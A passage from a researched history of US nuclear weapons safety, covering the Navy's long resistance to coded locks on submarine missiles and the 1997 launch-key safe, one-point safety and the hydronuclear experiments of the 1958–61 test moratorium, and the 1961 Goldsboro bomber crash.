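In 1990 the Navy's submarine missiles, the weapons most likely to survive a surprise attack, had no PALs. The Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Asks U.S.-Soviet ‘Fail-Safe Review’ to Avert an Unwarranted Missile Launch* (1990) reported that the Navy was the only service that had not put PALs on its nuclear weapons. That is probably too broad, since Kennedy's 1962 order had covered bombs for aircraft carriers in European waters.

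### The Navy's case

Navy officers tended to regard the locks as a solution to other people's problems. In the Naval Submarine League's *On Crimson Tide*, Admiral Holland, who had directed nuclear warfare planning on the Navy staff, traced the locks to the allied alert aircraft in Europe. He pictured a young Air Force captain standing beside the runway, holding up a blackboard with the code on it.

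A submarine has no allied crew, and a thief can hardly reach a missile in a submerged boat. Feaver (2017) describes PALs as protection against theft for weapons in remote places near likely battlefields. But Kennedy had also wanted to restrain American commanders, who include submarine captains.

The Navy argued that a launch required so many people that a code was unnecessary. Holland contrasted this with Minuteman, saying that the Air Force had cut the launch crew to two, from four on the older Titan, and decided that the two should need something from outside to launch. He dated this decision to the missile's early planning, which is hard to reconcile with the manuals that Blair quotes. But the events of 1977 support his reasoning, because SAC introduced the outside code when it let one of the two officers sleep.

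Another difficulty was that submarines on patrol keep radio silence to stay hidden, so headquarters cannot tell whether a message has arrived. A crew whose code did not work could not ask for another without breaking that silence. According to a 1988 article from the U.S. Naval Institute, accurate Soviet missiles could also threaten some of the communications facilities without which the submarines were "rendered ineffective".

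The Navy could not press this point very far, because its own officials were arguing the opposite. John Weinstein, of the Navy's nuclear warfare division, wrote for the Naval Submarine League in about 1988 that a launch order sent from Washington would reach the submarines. He cited relay aircraft that were always in the air over the Atlantic and the Pacific, checks of communications on every patrol by an agency outside the Navy, and two decades of "virtually unbroken" contact with submarines on alert. Weinstein was defending the submarines' share of the arsenal during arms talks, and a peacetime record is weak evidence of how communications would work in a nuclear war. But if he was right, a code sent with the launch order would have been as likely to arrive as the order.

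The Navy also argued that locks would weaken deterrence. Jerry Miller, who had taken part in a 1961 war game on the survival of Polaris, raised this concern in 1987 in the Naval Submarine League's *Discussions*. He feared that if PALs made the newer Trident missile much less reliable, the country would depend on it less, which would be bad for peace and for the Navy's future role. He did not claim to know how large the effect would be, and suggested that some young officers work it out.

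Rivalry between the services made the Navy more suspicious. According to Holland, advocates of land-based missiles first raised the question of unauthorized launches at sea in the late 1970s, and academics took it up later. He remarked that the most eloquent of these had gained their practical experience in the Air Force, a description that fits Blair.

### The safeguards on board

Weinstein quotes a memorandum of 27 September 1984 in which the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer, declared that no submarine commander was "empowered" to fire nuclear weapons without authorization from the President or a successor. Several officers besides the captain had to verify the order, and several held the keys that completed the firing circuit. The Navy screened everyone involved before they joined the program and monitored them afterwards.

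A second memorandum, from July 1986, gave more detail. Only a two-man team had access to the keys for the missiles' fire control system, only the captain had access to the launcher keys, and only the weapons officer had access to the firing key. The two-man team checked that an order was genuine, and the captain and the executive officer, the second in command, each checked it again. They also verified which missiles the order released. Both officers then had to authorize the launch separately, and the captain could stop it at any time.

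In the Naval Submarine League's *Crimson Tide*, Mel Lyman, a retired Navy captain and submariner, described how this worked in practice. He was responding to the 1995 film of the same name, in which a submarine's captain and executive officer fight over whether they have a valid order to launch. A real launch order came as an emergency action message, a short coded text sent to all American nuclear forces at once. It contained a value that had to exactly match a sealed one that the submarine carried under two-man control.

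If everything matched, the captain announced over the loudspeakers that higher authority had directed the release of nuclear weapons, and the executive officer repeated this over a separate telephone system. The weapons crew could act only if they heard both. In exercises the officers used different words, so no drill ever included a statement that nuclear weapons had been released.

### Permission and ability

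To launch, the crew needed nothing from outside except the message, and they judged for themselves whether it was genuine. Critics, as Miller summarized their view, disliked leaving the launch under the direct control of military personnel on board, and wanted PALs on all the Navy's missiles with civilians in charge of the codes. Harvard's Kennedy School held a conference on the subject in February 1986. Barry Blechman, who directed the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that there was "absolutely no excuse" for the Navy's lack of PALs.

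The 1984 memorandum described a captain's authority, which did not really answer critics who were asking what a crew was able to do. Weinstein went further and claimed that the safeguards prevented any "single individual or group of individuals" from releasing a weapon. The claim is convincing for one person and for most small groups, but it cannot be true of a group that included everyone with a key. To stop such a group, the Navy was relying on discipline. Miller more or less admitted this when he complained that the critics gave too little credit to "special trust and confidence", a phrase from officers' commissions.

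The critics' case also had weaknesses. In Miller's account they offered invented scenarios, and he mentions no real crew that had come close to launching without orders. Nor could anyone calculate the odds of a conspiracy among screened and trained officers. The Navy could show that such a plot would need many people, but the critics could show that those aboard the submarine would be enough. Neither point settled whether the remaining risk justified a lock.

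The critics had a better argument about nuclear cruise missiles, which the Navy was putting on many of its smaller ships. Some independent experts feared that more sailors would have access to these missiles and that someone might fire one without the President's approval.

The argument over mutiny also left out honest mistakes. A large crew is good protection against a plot, because somebody will probably refuse to join, but much weaker protection against a false order that has passed the checks, because everyone carrying it out believes he is doing his duty.

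### The Kirkpatrick commission

In February 1990 Senator Sam Nunn of Georgia, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, called for a "fail-safe review" of American nuclear weapons. He thought the danger of war had fallen as the Soviet bloc changed, but the danger of an accidental or unauthorized launch had not. He wanted experts who were not already responsible for the weapons' safety to conduct the review, and he threatened to arrange it through the Senate if the Pentagon refused. He also hoped President George H. W. Bush would challenge the Soviet Union to review its own weapons.

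Defense Secretary Dick Cheney chartered a federal advisory committee, usually known as the Fail-Safe and Risk Reduction Commission. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, chaired it, and retired admiral R. L. J. Long was her deputy. The commission reported in 1992, which Lyman mistakenly gives as the year of its creation. Berghofer (2025), in *Guarding the unthinkable*, dates its work to 1990–92.

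The government has released only a heavily redacted version of the commission's report. *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington organization that Nunn co-chairs, describes what remains. Cheney asked the commission whether the command system could both prevent unauthorized use and carry out a genuine order in time. He also asked whether coded controls on weapons at sea were desirable and feasible, and a working group considered electronic locks for all of those weapons.

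Another group studied devices that could destroy a missile after launch. Nunn favored these, but the Navy and Air Force feared that an enemy might learn to use them. *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024) counts more than fifty steps that came out of the commission. NTI found strong evidence that the Pentagon carried out the recommendation on submarines, but little public information about what happened to the destruct devices.

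In September 1991, while the commission was working, Bush ordered the Navy to put its shorter-range nuclear weapons into storage, which removed much of the problem of cruise missiles on smaller ships. From then on, according to the Naval Submarine League's *Nuclear Posture Review and the Navy*, only the ballistic missile submarines carried nuclear weapons from day to day.

The commission recommended that those submarines keep a critical component of the missile system in a locked safe on board. The crew would receive the combination from outside the submarine only when a launch was authorized. This was much simpler than putting an electronic lock in every warhead. Cheney endorsed the recommendation and directed the Navy to comply.

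President Bill Clinton kept the requirement. In September 1994 he approved the results of a review of US nuclear forces. The Department of Defense's *DOD Review Recommends Reduction in Nuclear Force* (1994) announced that every nuclear weapon system, "including submarines", should have coded control devices by 1997. Clinton then issued a directive that turned Cheney's instruction into a presidential order, which presumably made it harder for the Navy to delay.

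### A key in a safe

The Navy's Strategic Systems Programs, the office responsible for submarine missiles, had to design a system that met many conditions. According to Lyman, the system could not delay a launch, lengthen the emergency message or make the missiles less reliable. Crews still had to be able to test and maintain the weapons, fire test missiles while carrying real ones, and jettison a damaged missile in an emergency. Britain had bought the Trident II missile, so the designers also could not change any equipment that both navies used.

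The Navy moved the captain's key from a safe that two crew members could open together to a new safe whose combination nobody on board knows. The new safe has two locks with the same combination, and either one opens it, so a single broken lock cannot prevent a launch. A team from shore sets the combination in two groups that each know only half of it, much as two custodians had shared the combinations of some early mechanical locks in Europe.

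When a launch order arrives, the crew works out the safe's combination from a value in the message, using a method that the National Security Agency helped develop. Lyman calls it a "PAL value", so the message probably already carried it for other forces, which would explain why the Navy did not have to lengthen the message. The crew opens the safe while other launch preparations continue, so the extra step need not delay the launch.

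The value comes with the order, so the design also resolves most of the objection about communications. The Navy installed the system in every ballistic missile submarine during the summer of 1997 and put it fully into effect on 1 October. More than a year later, Lyman reported that it had worked as designed in exercises and test launches.

Lyman insists that this is use control but not a PAL, because it locks a component of the missile system rather than an individual weapon or launcher. Like the coded controls on bombers and Minuteman, it restrains the crew but would not protect a stolen warhead. It withholds a vital part from the crew, so it resembles the separate capsules of the early 1950s more than the locks Kennedy ordered. It suits a submarine because the crew are the only people likely to get near the missiles.

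### Why the Navy gave way

The Navy accepted the safe but not the critics' argument for it. Lyman gives two reasons for the decision. First, with the Cold War over, the country could let the submarines "stand a little further back in the fox-hole" if doing so reduced the risk of nuclear war and kept a credible force. Second, the safe gave a captain more confidence that an order was genuine. Separate organizations create the sealed value and the combination and distribute them by independent routes, and the two come together only at the highest levels of command. If both work, the order is very unlikely to be false.

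According to Lyman, the commission considered the possibility of a rogue crew and found the argument as "fallacious" as it had been during the Cold War. Much of the commission's report is still secret, so it is hard to check how firmly the commission said this or why.

His explanation is also incomplete. Giving the crew a second sealed value to compare would have increased the captain's confidence without locking anything away. Locking up the key matters only if the crew might otherwise launch without a valid order, deliberately or because they had misjudged a message. The Navy may have found the change easier to accept because it could treat the safe as a safeguard against misjudgment, without conceding that its officers might mutiny. But the safe restrains a crew acting deliberately as well as one that has misjudged a message.

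Holland was less reconciled, and thought that people who preferred mechanical interlocks to human ones would never be satisfied and that their real aim was nuclear disarmament. He also thought that more devices would be costly and would make selecting and training the right people seem less important.

### Britain's last resort

British submarines carry the same Trident II missile but have no PALs, "either physical or electronic" (Gower, 2019, *United Kingdom*). Gower, a retired rear admiral who commanded two submarines and later oversaw nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, attributes this to the "last resort" letters. Each new prime minister writes to the captain of every missile submarine, explaining what to do if an attack has destroyed the government and its means of sending orders. The captain may open the letter only after a long series of checks.

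If the combination were held on shore, the letter would be useless, because there might be nobody left to send the combination. Gower therefore infers that each submarine sails with all the information it needs to launch. Normally, two officers other than the captain authenticate an order from the prime minister.

The United States can rely more on presidential successors and airborne command posts to send an order after an attack. Britain is smaller and easier to paralyze with a single strike, so its government has more reason to trust the crew. Gower justifies Britain's choice by the danger that nobody will survive to give an order, whereas the U.S. Navy long pointed to the number of people a launch requires.

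### The second fail-safe review

Congress ordered another independent review in the defense authorization act for 2022 and told the Pentagon to conduct it much like Kirkpatrick's. The act cited new threats from cyber, space and information warfare. NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* describes the aim as finding ways to prevent unauthorized, inadvertent or mistaken use, including a launch in response to a false warning. Nunn had campaigned for the review since early 2020, thirty years after he proposed the first one.

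In September 2024 Andreasen expected the review's results that fall. The review did finish at about that time, but accounts differ on whether Congress has been briefed. NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* reports that the review ended in 2024 and that Congress has received a briefing. Berghofer wrote in October 2025 that the Trump administration had made no public statement about the review, and she assumed that Congress had not yet heard the results. NTI's account is probably more reliable, because NTI worked with Congress to get the review, while Berghofer was only inferring. The briefing may also have taken place after she wrote. Neither source describes the findings, so it is unclear whether the reviewers looked again at the submarines' safe.

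Nunn hoped that other countries would hold similar reviews, but there has been less progress on this. Berghofer knows of no comprehensive review by any nuclear-armed state except the United States. In February 2026, 75 senior figures called on all nuclear-armed states to strengthen their safeguards, according to the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's page *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*.

The Navy is developing a new nuclear-armed cruise missile for launch at sea. Hernandez (2026), in *The Evolution of Strategic Systems Programs Across 70 years*, lists it among the projects of the office that designed the 1997 system, but does not discuss how the Navy will control its use. The captain's safe would not automatically cover the missile, because the key inside is for the ballistic missile system. The Navy has a precedent for a separate control, since the Department of Defense's 1996 manual describes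 a coded system for enabling cruise missiles aboard submarines.

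## What is one-point safety, and what went wrong during the test moratorium?

American designers rely on one-point safety to guard against a nuclear explosion if a warhead falls from a crane or burns and its high explosive goes off. Under a 1968 standard, if the explosive detonates at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than that of four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. The safe that the Navy put aboard its submarines in 1997 keeps a crew from launching a missile without an order, but it offers no protection in such an accident.

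When a weapon fires properly, its detonators set off the explosive in a coordinated way that squeezes the pit evenly. An accident would more likely start the explosion in one place, such as where a fragment hits, and squeeze the pit unevenly. Designers try to ensure that this uneven squeeze releases almost no nuclear energy. The one-point safety standard applies to what happens once the explosive has gone off, so designers cannot meet it by making accidents rarer. Even if a weapon meets the standard, the blast will still scatter its plutonium.

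Nobody needed such a standard while crews kept the capsule apart from the bomb. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), a short history from Los Alamos, explains that the smaller and more efficient designs of 1955 and 1956 made it much harder, and sometimes impossible, to separate the nuclear material from the explosive. By 1961 peacetime safety depended on what Sandia Corporation called "two secondary methods", which were one-point-safe design and an electrical system that would not arm the weapon too early. The Pentagon later set separate numerical limits for the electrical system.

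### How one in a million became the rule

In June 1959 the heads of the three laboratories, Norris Bradbury of Los Alamos, Edward Teller of Livermore and Julius Molnar of Sandia, sent the AEC a model safety requirement. It allowed no more than four pounds of nuclear yield if the explosive detonated "by any means other than the intended firing system". This was broader than the later standard because it covered explosions that started at several points. It was also absolute, and the one-in-a-million probability was added only later.

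The three men deliberately left out a probability. They complained that the military's safety requirements had grown from one paragraph for an early long-range missile warhead to sixteen for a Navy antisubmarine missile. They also thought it "senseless" to require a level of reliability that nobody could prove, and said the same of safety.

Stevens quotes nearly the same wording from a requirement of 1963. Engineers generally took it to imply odds of about one in a million, but in 1967 they found that this figure could mean two different things. For one particular starting point, the chance of a nuclear yield was about one in 1,000. The explosion was also unlikely to start at that point, with odds of perhaps another one in 1,000. Multiplying the two gave the expected answer:

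1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Stevens distrusted this kind of arithmetic because errors in the separate estimates compound. If each chance were really one in 300, for example, the combined chance would be one in 90,000, about eleven times higher than the designers believed.

On 3 April 1968 the Military Liaison Committee, through which the Pentagon dealt with the AEC, sent the AEC the wording that became the standard. The chance of a nuclear yield had to be one in a million or less even if the explosion began at the worst possible point, so designers could no longer rely on it starting somewhere harmless. For the weak point in Stevens's example, this was a thousand times stricter than before.

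The laboratory heads were right that nobody could prove such a number. Engineers would have to set off about three million weapons without a failure to show by trials alone, with 95 percent confidence, that the chance is below one in a million. *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability*, by three Livermore officials (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987), puts the usual number of nuclear tests at fewer than ten per design. The one-in-a-million figure therefore expresses the designers' confidence in their calculations, which they check against a few experiments.

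The standard also doesn't cover accidents that set off the explosive at more than one point. In 1960 Los Alamos looked into a danger that engineers nicknamed "POPCORN", in which one weapon's accidental detonation sets off others stored or carried beside it. According to the National Security Archive, the laboratory returned to the question in 1975, and a letter that year warned that "there may be a problem".

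### Safety tests before the moratorium

In the 1950s designers could not reliably calculate whether a weapon was one-point safe. Their computers were too weak and their physical models too crude, so they had to build the device, set off its explosive at one point and measure the nuclear yield. A safe design would give almost none, while an unsafe one might give the equivalent of several tons of explosive or more. *One-point safe criterion*, an article in the online encyclopedia Citizendium, reports that a 1957 test called Pascal-A yielded 55 tons, more than 25,000 times the four-pound limit.

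These tests took up much of the laboratories' effort. Los Alamos tested its new designs 29 times in the series of 1955, 1956 and 1957, and Thorn and Westervelt count more than a third of those as safety tests. A bad result often led to more tests, because the designers had to change the weapon and check whether it still worked.

President Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend nuclear testing from 31 October 1958. The laboratories spent September and October on a last series of tests in Nevada, almost all of them on one-point safety. Some designs already proven at full yield also appeared to be safe, but others failed for reasons that nobody yet understood. The Soviet Union held two more tests in November and then stopped as well. Meanwhile, the United States went on producing and deploying the designs that had apparently passed.

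### The warning of June 1959

With no tests to prepare, the designers had time to study the puzzling results. In June 1959 Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer of Los Alamos reported a finding "of such a grave nature" that they thought they should write it up at once. Whether a weapon was safe seemed to depend heavily on where the explosion started. A design that passed a test at one point could therefore fail at another, and earlier tests had not necessarily tried the worst point. Osborne and Sayer warned that several weapons in the stockpile, or about to enter it, might not be one-point safe.

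The warning cast doubt on four weapon systems that had become operational in 1958. The military immediately restricted how its people could handle them, and production of some stopped. One of the four was the B28, a new thermonuclear bomb. Miller and colleagues write that the Strategic Air Command effectively grounded the bomb by suspending its missions in Europe at a time of high international tension.

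Los Alamos could redesign the weapons, but it could not test the new versions. It could also add a mechanical device to block a nuclear explosion, but that was unattractive and in some important cases impossible. The only other option was to leave the weapons unchanged and accept the restrictions, just when the Air Force wanted more bombers loaded and ready. Seven new designs entered the stockpile during the moratorium, so the problem extended beyond weapons already in service.

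### "Not a nuclear weapon test"

On 26 August 1959 Los Alamos proposed measuring the danger with what its scientists called hydronuclear experiments. They would detonate a weapon's high explosive around too little nuclear material to produce a nuclear explosion in the usual sense. They could then judge from the faint reaction how the complete weapon would behave in an accident.

Bradbury wanted political cover for the people who would do this work. He wrote that they had to be confident that it was "honest and consistent with established national policy" and that the President understood its full implications, whether or not the government announced it. In September John McCone, the AEC's chairman, replied that Eisenhower had decided to go ahead. The government would not announce the work immediately but would have a statement ready in case it needed one.

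McCone told Eisenhower on 18 December that the laboratory would be ready early in January, and that no experiment would release more nuclear energy than one pound of explosive. On 29 December Eisenhower said publicly that the country would continue "laboratory-type experiments" while refraining from weapon tests. A message to Bradbury two days later confirmed the President's approval and stated that such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test" under the moratorium.

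That reading was easier to defend because nobody had defined a nuclear explosion or discussed such small experiments when the moratorium began. Thorn and Westervelt suggest that a nuclear explosion could reasonably be defined as one that releases at least about as much energy per unit of weight as ordinary explosive. The experiments fell far below this. Herbert Scoville, a prominent opponent of nuclear testing, later agreed that they were not bomb tests, reasoning that they had no nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt point out that some did have a yield, though a negligible one.

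The secrecy of the experiments is harder to defend than their physics. The moratorium was voluntary and the experiments were too small for an outsider to detect, so the Soviet government had to rely on an American interpretation that it had never been told about. Few people outside Los Alamos knew of the work until George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, mentioned it in a memoir in 1976. While negotiating a complete test ban, Carter administration officials argued at length about which experiments it should allow, and most did not know that Los Alamos had already faced the question. They settled on a yield limit of 100 pounds, 250 times the largest yield in the Los Alamos program.

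### What the experiments showed

Los Alamos ran the first experiment underground at a remote site on 12 January 1960, and eight more by 11 February. A second series, which started the explosion at a different point, ended on 15 March, and the team then moved on to another weapon. By 1 April, the team had answered the most urgent questions. The largest release of nuclear energy in these experiments up to then equaled about a thousandth of a pound of explosive.

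Los Alamos carried out 35 such experiments, and Livermore did fewer, in Nevada. Only a few reached the point at which a chain reaction could sustain itself. The largest, in June 1961, released energy equivalent to four-tenths of a pound of explosive, within the limit McCone had given Eisenhower. The program ended when the Soviet Union resumed full-scale testing on 1 September 1961 and President Kennedy ordered the laboratories to prepare to do the same.

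The experiments confirmed that some weapons needed changes. Los Alamos already had a fix for the first weapon, because it had happened to test a safer version at full yield before the moratorium. The laboratory could alter the existing weapons and change production, confident that the weapons would still work. Thorn and Westervelt do not name the weapon, but it was probably the B28, since Miller and colleagues describe the same good luck with that bomb.

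Another weapon was about to enter production, and its results were "notably discouraging". The scientists learned enough to specify a safe version, but they had never tested one and did not know what its yield would be. Delivery had to wait until well after American testing resumed in late 1961, and finding a design that was both safe and powerful enough took a long series of tests. Miller and colleagues describe a similar case, the B43 bomb, which Los Alamos judged in 1961 not to be one-point safe under all conditions.

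Thorn and Westervelt cite the 1966 Palomares accident, in which a B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft over Spain, as evidence of the first remedy's value. They say the high explosive in one of the bombs detonated, although Stevens records two detonations. The accident scattered plutonium over the fields but produced no nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that an unaltered bomb would have been over a thousand times as likely to produce a sizeable nuclear yield.

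They do not say what the chance was to begin with. If the altered bomb just met the later standard of one in a million, the original would have had a chance of more than one in 1,000 each time its explosive went off. Even the older bomb would then very probably not have caused a nuclear explosion at Palomares. But a country that kept bombers in the air with such weapons could expect more than one crash, and a one-in-1,000 chance is a serious risk when a nuclear explosion might destroy a town.

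### The Polaris warhead

Livermore had not managed to make the W47, the warhead for the Navy's Polaris missile, one-point safe before the moratorium, and it could not hold the tests it needed to develop a version that was. So it added a mechanical safing device, which would prevent a nuclear yield until the weapon armed. Other weapons had used such devices successfully, and Livermore had preferred mechanical obstacles since the laboratories' first discussions with Carl Carlson.

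According to Sandia Corporation's 1961 report, if a weapon is one-point safe by design, engineers need only keep electrical power from arming it. If safety depends on a mechanical device like this, they must also keep the device from operating too soon, because an accident afterwards could produce a nuclear yield. They might therefore want to monitor the device, but every electrical connection into a weapon gives stray current another way in. The report accepted that monitoring could be worth this small risk.

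The W47's device failed in the opposite way. Chemical corrosion built up inside the warhead and, in many of the samples inspectors took from the stockpile, stopped the mechanism from completing its arming movement. A large fraction of the Polaris warheads would have been duds, and the number was growing as they aged. Miller and colleagues give no percentage, but by 1959 the laboratories were aiming for as few as one dud in 200 in most weapons.

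A jammed device met the demand that the weapon "never" detonate by accident, but it also kept the weapon from meeting the demand that it "always" work when ordered. The affected missiles were the ones the country expected to survive a Soviet attack. Navy officers later objected that coded locks might make submarine missiles less reliable, but a device meant to prevent accidents had already made them less reliable.

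Livermore's engineers found no practical way to repair the mechanism, so they replaced the warhead's primary, the fission bomb that triggers a thermonuclear weapon, with one they knew to be one-point safe. The replacement required a nuclear test, which was possible only because the moratorium had ended.

A safety change caused a similar problem at Los Alamos with the W52, a warhead for the Army's Sergeant missile. In 1959 two accidents with its type of high explosive killed six people at the laboratory. The designers switched to a less sensitive explosive and relied on calculations and nonnuclear experiments, without a nuclear test, to show that the warhead would still work. They were so confident that they did not test it promptly when testing resumed, and it entered the stockpile in April 1962. When they finally tested it, it gave only a fraction of the expected yield. They corrected and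 retested it within three months.

### The argument over mechanical devices

Livermore remained interested in mechanical safing after the trouble with Polaris. After Palomares, the Air Force asked a committee under Teller how to reduce the risk of a nuclear yield in an accident. The committee wanted mechanical devices studied and, if feasible, used in all bombs. In December 1966 Marvin Martin of Livermore proposed a device based on the laboratory's designs from the early 1960s. Jack Howard of Sandia wrote to Teller the following March to urge caution, because the proposal would combine protection against accidents with use control, which Sandia had always kept separate.

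A dispute in 1967 showed that people might also remove such a device's protection too early. Livermore was preparing Project Gasbuggy, a nuclear explosion under New Mexico to release natural gas. The primary was not one-point safe, and Livermore planned to remove its mechanical safing before lowering the explosive down the hole. Bob Reed, Sandia's member of the safety study group, objected. Stevens recounts that Reed won, and Livermore had to postpone the shot and change the equipment so that it could remove the safing underground. Livermore's test director then attacked Reed personally and asked Howard, without success, to remove Reed from such groups.

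By 1991 the official rules required a warhead to be one-point safe "inherently", meaning without help from a mechanical device. The Livermore physicist Ray Kidder thought this might be a mistake. In *Report to Congress* (1991), he points out that an inherently safe warhead can still give a large nuclear yield if its explosive goes off almost simultaneously at all the detonators. A mechanical device can prevent that too, so a warhead that has one but fails the inherent standard may be safer than a warhead that meets it. Kidder adds that designers had by then used mechanical safing successfully for more than twenty years. This is a good argument about accidents, but the W47 shows why the people who had to rely on the weapons might prefer inherent safety.

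### Did safety require testing?

The laboratories took the moratorium as a warning against another one. Thorn and Westervelt conclude that a country that depends on nuclear weapons "can get into serious trouble" when it stops testing, and that Los Alamos had a safer version of its first weapon ready only by chance. The issue became urgent again in the 1980s, when members of Congress proposed tighter limits on tests.

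In March 1987 five representatives and Senator Edward Kennedy asked Livermore to let Kidder study whether past faults in the stockpile showed that testing was necessary. The laboratory's director agreed, but also had George Miller, who ran its defense programs, write a separate report. Miller and colleagues found that fifteen weapon types, about a third of those that had entered the stockpile since 1958, had needed nuclear tests after deployment to identify or correct a problem. Seven of the fifteen had problems involving one-point safety. Most of the other problems raised doubts about whether the weapon would work, for instance after years in storage or in extreme cold.

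The same report admits that the laboratories had fixed most faults without nuclear tests. When corrosion threatened to weaken the W58, a later Polaris warhead, designers solved the problem using calculations and data from an earlier test of another weapon. Miller and colleagues argue that this worked only because the designers had developed their judgment through testing, and that it could fade within three to five years of a ban. The laboratory had an obvious interest in this conclusion. But Los Alamos did have to assemble a new team for its hydronuclear experiments, because many of its testing experts had moved to other work less than a year into the moratorium.

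The list of seven weapons is weaker evidence for endless testing than it looks. Six were designs from the years around the moratorium, when the laboratories had only just learned how much the outcome depended on where an explosion began. The seventh was a recent weapon that could not be named in the report. A test resolved a new concern about its one-point safety under certain conditions.

Kidder returned to the subject in July 1991, after the laboratory directors had raised new safety concerns in Congress and the President's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, had cited them as a reason to continue testing. He answered that safety faults generally come from a weapon's design. Age makes a warhead less likely to work but does not usually make an accident more dangerous. If so, the country could correct the known faults with a limited number of tests and would not need to keep testing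 indefinitely to keep the weapons safe.

Kidder thought 10 to 20 tests would be enough. Once the older types were retired, the main weapons without a less sensitive explosive would be three warheads for the Minuteman and Trident missiles. A new design had typically needed about six tests, so three would need roughly 20. Adapting existing warheads for two of the three, at two tests each, would reduce the total to 10. The estimate depended heavily on those retirements. If the government kept to its existing schedule and wanted every remaining weapon to have all the newest safety features, Kidder put the number at about 100. A 1990 review of the stockpile had recommended such features without considering how many tests they would require.

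Kidder and the Livermore officials therefore disagreed less than their conclusions suggest. Kidder accepted that a new explosive called for nuclear tests, as the W52 had shown. But checking whether a design was one-point safe required much less testing. Computers had improved enough since 1988 to show where an explosion would be most dangerous, but not enough to certify a weapon as safe. Hydronuclear experiments could help again, and Kidder thought that adequate safety tests could stay below a yield limit equivalent to about twenty pounds of explosive, far below the 150 kilotons that the United States then allowed in its tests.

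Larger tests were needed mainly to show that a weapon would still explode properly after designers had made it safer. During the moratorium, Los Alamos could identify a safe design without such a test, but could not promise the military that it would work. The government could also have reduced the danger by keeping doubtful weapons off aircraft, as Kidder recommended in 1991 for warheads without the newest protections. That would have reduced readiness, and the Strategic Air Command was unwilling to give up either readiness or yield.

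The best argument for continued testing, which Kidder partly conceded, is that a design fault may go unnoticed until long after the weapon enters service, so nobody can be sure of having found the last one. But finding a fault does not always require a new test. Less than eight months into the moratorium, Osborne and Sayer discovered the most serious faults of their time by reviewing the results of tests the laboratory had already done.

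## How do engineers keep an accident from firing a weapon?

A one-point-safe bomb can still explode at full yield if an accident triggers its firing system. This nearly happened in North Carolina four days after Kennedy took office. Later crashes in Spain and Greenland set off the high explosive in six bombs, though with no nuclear yield. By the end of the 1960s, engineers at Sandia doubted that anyone could predict what a crash or fire would do to a weapon's wiring, and they were looking for a design whose safety didn't depend on such predictions.

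### Goldsboro

SAC had begun keeping some bombers in the air with nuclear weapons aboard. One, a B-52, was refueling over the Atlantic when the tanker's crew noticed fuel leaking from the bomber's right wing. Bickelman (1961), in *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base*, reports that the leak grew until the aircraft lost 37,000 pounds of fuel in about two minutes. The pilot lost control while preparing to land, and the bomber broke up near the town of Goldsboro at about 12:30 a.m. on 24 January 1961. Five of the eight crew members survived. Two Mark 39 thermonuclear bombs fell from the wreck. Each was about 260 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013).

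The first bomb went through almost every step of a real attack. Safety pins kept its power supply from starting, and the crew could pull them out before a strike using cords that ran to the cockpit. When the fuselage tore apart, it pulled the cords. The bomb's batteries came on, its timer ran, its parachute opened, and it landed upright with its nose about 18 inches deep in the soil. The impact produced a firing signal, according to a later Sandia review quoted in *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013). One switch inside the bomb was still set to "safe" and blocked the signal.

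The second bomb's parachute did not open. It hit the ground before its timer had finished and broke apart far below the surface, so it never got the high voltage it needed to fire. Its safety switch appeared to read "arm", but investigators took it apart and found that the impact had wrecked it and that its contacts had never reached that position. Stevens records that crews dug to 50 feet without finding a part that contained uranium. The Air Force then bought an easement so that nobody could dig there without permission.

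Official accounts disagree on some details. *Brush with Catastrophe*, a National Archives article (Hancock, 2021), dates the crash to 23 January, perhaps because it happened so soon after midnight. Richard Brodie, who wrote the later Sandia review in 1987, thought that the break-up had pulled the pin from only one bomb and that the other's high explosive had detonated on impact. Bickelman reported that both bombs had lost their pins and that neither had detonated. Bickelman's version is more convincing, because the first people on the scene also thought an explosion had made the second bomb's crater, and investigators rejected this only after they dug up the pieces inside it. Brodie may have repeated the early assumption.

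### One switch

Bickelman concluded that the safety features of both bombs had "behaved in a normal manner". Parker Jones, who supervised Sandia's work on weapon system safety, was much more critical in a 1969 memorandum titled "How I learned to mistrust the H-Bomb". According to The Commercial Dispatch's *U.S. came close to nuclear disaster in 1961* (2013), Jones counted four safety mechanisms on the bomb. One had no effect in flight, and the aircraft's break-up had defeated two more, leaving only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" between the country and a catastrophe. Jones judged the bomb not safe enough for airborne alert.

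The two men agreed about what had happened. Bickelman checked whether each part had worked as its designers intended, and each had. Jones looked at how much protection remained, which is a better test of safety, because a bomb that has lost three of its four safeguards has come close to detonating even if the fourth works.

The fourth was also less dependable than it looked. Wellerstein quotes a film Sandia made for its own staff, in which an engineer recalls about thirty incidents where the switch had operated inadvertently. Only 28 volts from the aircraft were needed to move it. In 1962 ground crew unloaded four Mark 28 bombs from an alert aircraft overseas and found that a similar safety switch in each bomb was in the armed position. According to Stevens, Paul Souder of Sandia spent seven months looking for the cause. A loose nut in a junction box had connected an unused heating circuit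 to an arming line, bypassing the control box that was supposed to keep the bombs safe.

In January 1963 Defense Secretary McNamara told a meeting that "literally the failure of two wires to cross" had prevented a nuclear explosion in North Carolina. Crossed wires could move the kind of switch whose position had prevented the explosion, as Souder's loose nut had shown, so McNamara's description was not as loose as it may sound.

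Sandia's reviews after the Klee report had led it to design a modification for the Mark 39 before the crash. The modification included removing the cords that pulled the pins, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). General Power of SAC had also complained about the cords in 1959. After Goldsboro, the Air Force kept this type of bomb in storage until it had made the change. Stevens knew of no procedure at the time for checking whether the services installed such safety kits promptly.

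### Palomares and Thule

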